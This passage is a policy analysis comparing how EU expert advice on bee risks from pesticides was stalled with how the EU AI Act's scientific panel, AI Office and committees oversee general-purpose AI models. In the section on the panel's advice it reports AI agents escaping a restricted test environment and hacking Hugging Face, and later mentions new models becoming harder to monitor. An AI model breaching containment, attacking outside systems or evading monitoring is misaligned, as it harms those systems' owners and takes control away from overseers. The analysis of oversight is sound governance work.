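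Despite the ban, several member states allowed the use of neonicotinoids through emergency authorisations, which they can grant for pesticides that lack normal approval. Member states refused to support a Commission proposal to stop Romania and Lithuania from granting these authorisations (EU Reporter, 2019). In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-162/21 that governments may not use emergency authorisations to get around such a ban. In June 2026, according to PAN Europe, the Commission had still not finished revising its guidance on emergency authorisations to reflect the ruling.

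### What the Court said about newer science

The manufacturers had already challenged earlier restrictions from May 2013, when the Commission banned the use of the same three substances on many crops that attract bees. EFSA's bee guidance was not finished then, so EFSA drew on the scientific opinion that its pesticides panel had published in 2012. Bayer argued, among other things, that the evidence did not justify the restrictions. It lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in May 2021 (case C-499/18 P).

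The Court held that the Commission may review an approval at any time and may restrict a substance while scientific uncertainty remains. The Commission does not need an exhaustive risk assessment before taking a precautionary measure, because the precautionary principle exists for cases where the science is incomplete. It therefore did not have to wait for a finished and endorsed method before acting on newer knowledge.

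PAN Europe infers from the judgment that EFSA can apply the 2023 guidance now, without endorsement. This seems right for reviews that the Commission orders, but it is less clear for ordinary approvals and renewals, where the law refers to the guidance available when the company applied. The case also concerned the 2012 opinion rather than a guidance document, and the judgment allows the Commission to act on newer science but does not require it to.

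EFSA also used the 2013 guidance on sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that the EU approved in 2015 on condition that the producer supply more data on bees. With those data, EFSA found a low risk in permanent greenhouses but could not rule out a high risk to bees outdoors. Member states did not reach a qualified majority for or against a restriction, even in the appeal committee, so in April 2022 the Commission limited the substance to permanent greenhouses. It acted without a majority on this substance, though it had not done so to adopt the guidance.

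### Flupyradifurone

For flupyradifurone, another insecticide, the missing endorsement had the opposite effect. The EU approved it for ten years in 2015, after EFSA had found a "low" risk to honey bees, as PAN Europe noted in a March 2026 letter. In 2022 EFSA could not exclude serious risks to wild bees, but in July 2025 the EU still extended the approval by three and a half years, to June 2029.

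In March 2026, according to PAN Europe, the Commission acknowledged that a lack of suitable guidance had prevented an adequate evaluation of flupyradifurone's effects on bees other than honey bees. It added that EFSA could assess those risks under the 2023 guidance once the EU had amended the data requirements and uniform principles. PAN Europe replied that the Commission could order a review at once, as it had for the neonicotinoids, and counted 44 peer-reviewed studies of the substance's effects on bees.

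The neonicotinoid precedent supports PAN Europe on the Commission's power to order a review. It does not settle whether the studies would be enough for a firm conclusion, which EFSA could find out only by doing the assessment. The Commission's explanation is also partly circular, because the Commission had repeatedly declined to adopt the missing guidance without the member states.

PAN Europe's *Flupyradifurone* (2026) reported in September that the European Parliament's environment committee had opposed a Commission proposal to allow higher residues of flupyradifurone in rapeseed. The vote did not affect the substance's approval.

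Under current rules, the 2023 guidance, if endorsed, would apply to already approved substances mainly when their approvals came up for renewal. The proposed Food and Feed Safety Omnibus would give many substances approval with no time limit. Germany asked how new guidance would then reach them. According to EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network meeting* (2026), the Commission answered that it would periodically select substances for full renewal or a targeted reassessment, and that new guidance could be a reason to select one. The bee guidance would therefore apply to substances with unlimited approval only if the authorities chose to reassess them, though product authorisations would still expire after at most fifteen years.

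## What the case implies for scientific advice on AI

EFSA could write the bee guidance but could not make anyone use it. Expert bodies on AI are in a similar position, and some are so new that governments could still change the rules they work under.

Earlier comparisons between AI oversight and the regulation of pesticides or food have used the United States as their model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them, notes that a US manufacturer needs an experimental use permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and that the Environmental Protection Agency can block the tests if the safety data are insufficient. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society, treats food and drug regulation as a precedent and argues that regulators will need a new technical discipline to classify and test algorithms. No published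 work appears to apply the bee guidance to AI. The comparison that follows is therefore new, and it rests on one pesticide case and on AI institutions that are only months or a few years old.

### From the scientific panel to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models. Since June 2026 it has had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission, and none may work for a provider.

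The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert". Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter category of models with systemic risk. Providers of models in that category must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. After an alert, the Commission decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes. It must inform the AI Board, which consists of member-state representatives, but does not need the Board's consent.

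Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a majority of the panel's members, and the AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. If the Office decides to take no measures, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. Yet it must give reasons when it refuses to obtain information from a provider for the panel. It must also answer national authorities that ask it to enforce the law, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and is separate from the omnibus on pesticides.

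| Advice or request | Who decides | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (31 of 60 panel members) | AI Office | Decision within two weeks, no stated duty to give reasons |
| Panel's request for a provider's documents (20 of 60 members) | AI Office | Decision within two weeks, with reasons for a refusal |
| National authority's request for action on an AI system that the AI Office supervises | AI Office | Within four months, a plan to act or reasons for not acting |
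| UN panel's reports | Each government | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Each government | None |

The AI Act also has a counterpart to the pesticide committee. Article 98 creates a committee of member-state representatives that votes on implementing acts under the examination procedure. These acts include the detailed rules for evaluating models and fining their providers.

Until 2026, a committee could also have voted on whether to approve the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary text that describes how providers can meet their duties. The Digital Omnibus removed that option on the grounds that the code has limited legal effect. The AI Office and the AI Board still assess whether the code is adequate, and if it is, providers may rely on it. The AI text closest in function to the bee guidance therefore does not depend on a committee vote.

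Governments also receive advice on AI from two international sources. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who are to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU panel. No government has to respond to either source, which makes the advice easy to ignore but also means that no committee can delay it.

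### Alerts that need someone else to act

Like the bee guidance, an alert has no effect until another body acts on it, and the panel depends on that body for much of its work. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the Commission chooses the experts for each task. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

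Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from its scientific panel to monitor models from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

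Since then the panel has given advice quickly. In July 2026, AI agents from the US company OpenAI escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October. By 23 November it had contributed to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

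Six weeks is fast compared with the five years the Commission spent seeking agreement on the bee guidance. But questions demand little of the Commission, whereas the bee guidance could have led to products being taken off the market. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the November meeting, so it is unclear how the AI Office would handle one about a widely used model.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

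The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10^25 and fall into the stricter category, although it would hardly be more dangerous.

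Legislators had to choose how many models to burden with extra duties and how much risk to leave uncovered by those duties. EFSA's triggers for bees involved a similar choice, but they followed from a stated limit on harm, a 7 per cent loss in colony size. The AI Act does not state what harm to expect from a model trained with 10^25 operations, or how likely that harm is.

A badly placed threshold does less damage for AI than for pesticides, however, because crossing it brings extra duties rather than a refusal. The threshold is also only a presumption, and the Commission can place a model below it in the stricter category, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

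The larger value judgement comes later, when somebody has to decide whether a particular model's risks are acceptable. Under the code of practice, the provider sets and justifies its own criteria for this decision, much as if pesticide manufacturers had proposed the 7 per cent limit for bees themselves. The provider also decides who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines these four roles.

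Several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers criticised this dependence in an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wrote that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, which the EU should be able to verify. Developers know their models best, and a limit that governments set today might soon measure the wrong thing. These are good reasons to let developers propose a limit, but weaker reasons to let them judge whether it is strict enough, because they earn money from releasing the model.

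### Late standards and postponed duties

While governments disagreed about the bee guidance, assessors kept using the 2002 scheme. The closest case in AI concerns "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applications or score people for credit. Most of the duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were some national authorities.

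The Digital Omnibus therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties were originally due to apply. When standards are missing, the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself and put them to the committee. But the Omnibus lists common specifications among the things that were late. The Commission had a way around the obstacle, as it had with the bee guidance, but did not use it in time.

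A type of AI system already on the market when the duties start can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged. Pesticides approved without a time limit would raise a similar problem.

Unlike in the bee case, Parliament and the Council decided on the postponement openly and set dates for the duties to start, whereas nobody ever set a date for the bee guidance. Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission had wanted to start the duties only after confirming that standards and other tools were available, but both legislators rejected this. There is also a fair argument for waiting, because without standards, companies would pay more to comply and national authorities might interpret the same duty differently.

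### Confidential positions and confidential evidence

The AI Act's committee works under the same regulation as the pesticide committee, so the Pollinis judgments on access to documents should also apply to it. In practice, the public still learns little about what each government wants. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists the topics that member states discussed in November but attributes no position to any state.

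This secrecy matters less than it did for bees, because governments do not vote on whether the Commission investigates a model. Secrecy about evidence is more serious for AI. When the AI Office obtains a provider's documents for the panel, only the rapporteur in charge of the task and two contributors may see them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the experts who vote for it may have to trust their colleagues' account of the documents.

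Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because the documents may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The panel is otherwise fairly open. Its secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and interests. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless they contain confidential business information or touch on the EU's strategic interests. But the publication rule does not mention alerts or the AI Office's decisions to close them.

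### Where AI differs from pesticides

Delays in adopting a test method may do more harm in AI than in pesticides. A pesticide company has to prove its case for approval before it sells anything, and assessors can fall back on an older test if a new one is delayed. The provider of a general-purpose model needs no such approval in the EU, so without an agreed test, a model can be released with little more than its developer's own checks.

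The period before release is a particular weakness. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which put the Hugging Face hack in a grey area, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers the US permit for testing unregistered pesticides relevant because it covers the equivalent stage for pesticides.

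AI assessors depend more than pesticide assessors do on the companies they assess. A pesticide applicant must submit a full dossier, whereas the AI panel has to request documents through the AI Office and show that it cannot do its task without them.

Measurement is also less settled for AI than it was for bees, and the open questions are more basic. Single-dose tests on honey bees were already standard in 2013, and the ten-day test became standard within a few years. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that the AI Office was still seeking expert input in November 2026 on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. That autumn the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A test designed for one AI model may not work on its successor, whereas honey bees react to poisons much as they did in 2013. Methods for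 evaluating AI therefore need to come into use faster than the bee guidance did and be easier to replace.

The greatest difference is that member states cannot stop the Commission from using its powers over AI in the way they held up the bee guidance. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

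The bee case still suggests caution, because the Commission did not use its power to act alone in that case either. According to the New York Times article, fears about competitiveness have slowed implementation of the AI Act, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Advice on general-purpose models is therefore more likely to stall inside the Commission than in a committee of member states.

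### Possible remedies

Governments could settle how much harm is acceptable before scientists design the tests. The revision of the bee guidance followed roughly this order, which removed one dispute but did not lead to endorsement. For AI, legislators might state how much a new model may raise the chance of a successful cyberattack on a hospital. The main objection is that nobody can yet measure such an increase reliably, so nobody could check whether a model met the limit, and it would have little effect. Governments may also want to reopen a limit once they see its consequences, as many did with the 7 per cent limit. A provisional limit, with a review date and an estimate of which products it would affect, would be more realistic.

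A deadline could let guidance take effect after a year unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it, so inaction would no longer block it. A method could then become binding even if 14 of the 27 governments opposed it. The main objection is that this would dilute democratic accountability, the same objection the Commission raised in 2000 to giving a food authority regulatory power.

The advice can also be wrong. If adoption had been automatic, the 2013 guidance would have applied from July 2014, including a screening step for bumble bees that almost no substance could pass. Tests for AI are even less mature, so automatic adoption would be hard to defend. Requiring a public vote by a fixed date would be safer, because it would leave the decision with governments but stop them from postponing it indefinitely.

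The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, operates under a milder rule. It can make recommendations to governments and financial supervisors, who must either act or justify their inaction. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council, but it cannot force anyone to comply. A similar rule for AI could require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing a qualified alert, leaving out trade secrets and details useful to attackers. This would be a small change, since the AI Office must already give its reasons to national authorities.

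A duty to publish reasons can become a formality. The Commission said it had not adopted the bee guidance because member states did not agree, but it did not mention its own power to proceed. A published reason would be useful only if it answered the panel's main findings and if Parliament or another outside body examined it. Even so, this remedy fits the AI panel best, because it leaves the decision with the Commission and does little damage if the panel is wrong.

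Publishing each government's votes would let citizens see who opposed a method and ask why. Governments might respond by bargaining in private before the meeting, and national experts might speak less frankly about weaknesses in the science. A committee can shelve a text without voting on it, so governments' written positions would have to be published too. For general-purpose AI models, publication would matter mainly for implementing acts, since the Commission takes enforcement decisions itself.

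Authorities can use a new method before anyone formally adopts it, as EFSA did for the neonicotinoids. The AI Office could try out the panel's evaluation methods on models that already concern it. Providers would object that they cannot prepare for a test they have never seen. The Court's 2021 judgment against Bayer would help the Office little, because it concerned precautionary restrictions on pesticides and may not support fines under the AI Act. A dangerous model could also pass an unproven test.

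The AI Office could limit these problems by using new methods to choose which models to investigate and waiting for firmer evidence before imposing a fine. Using the methods in the interim would still depend on the Commission being willing to open a case, as it was for the neonicotinoids but not for flupyradifurone.
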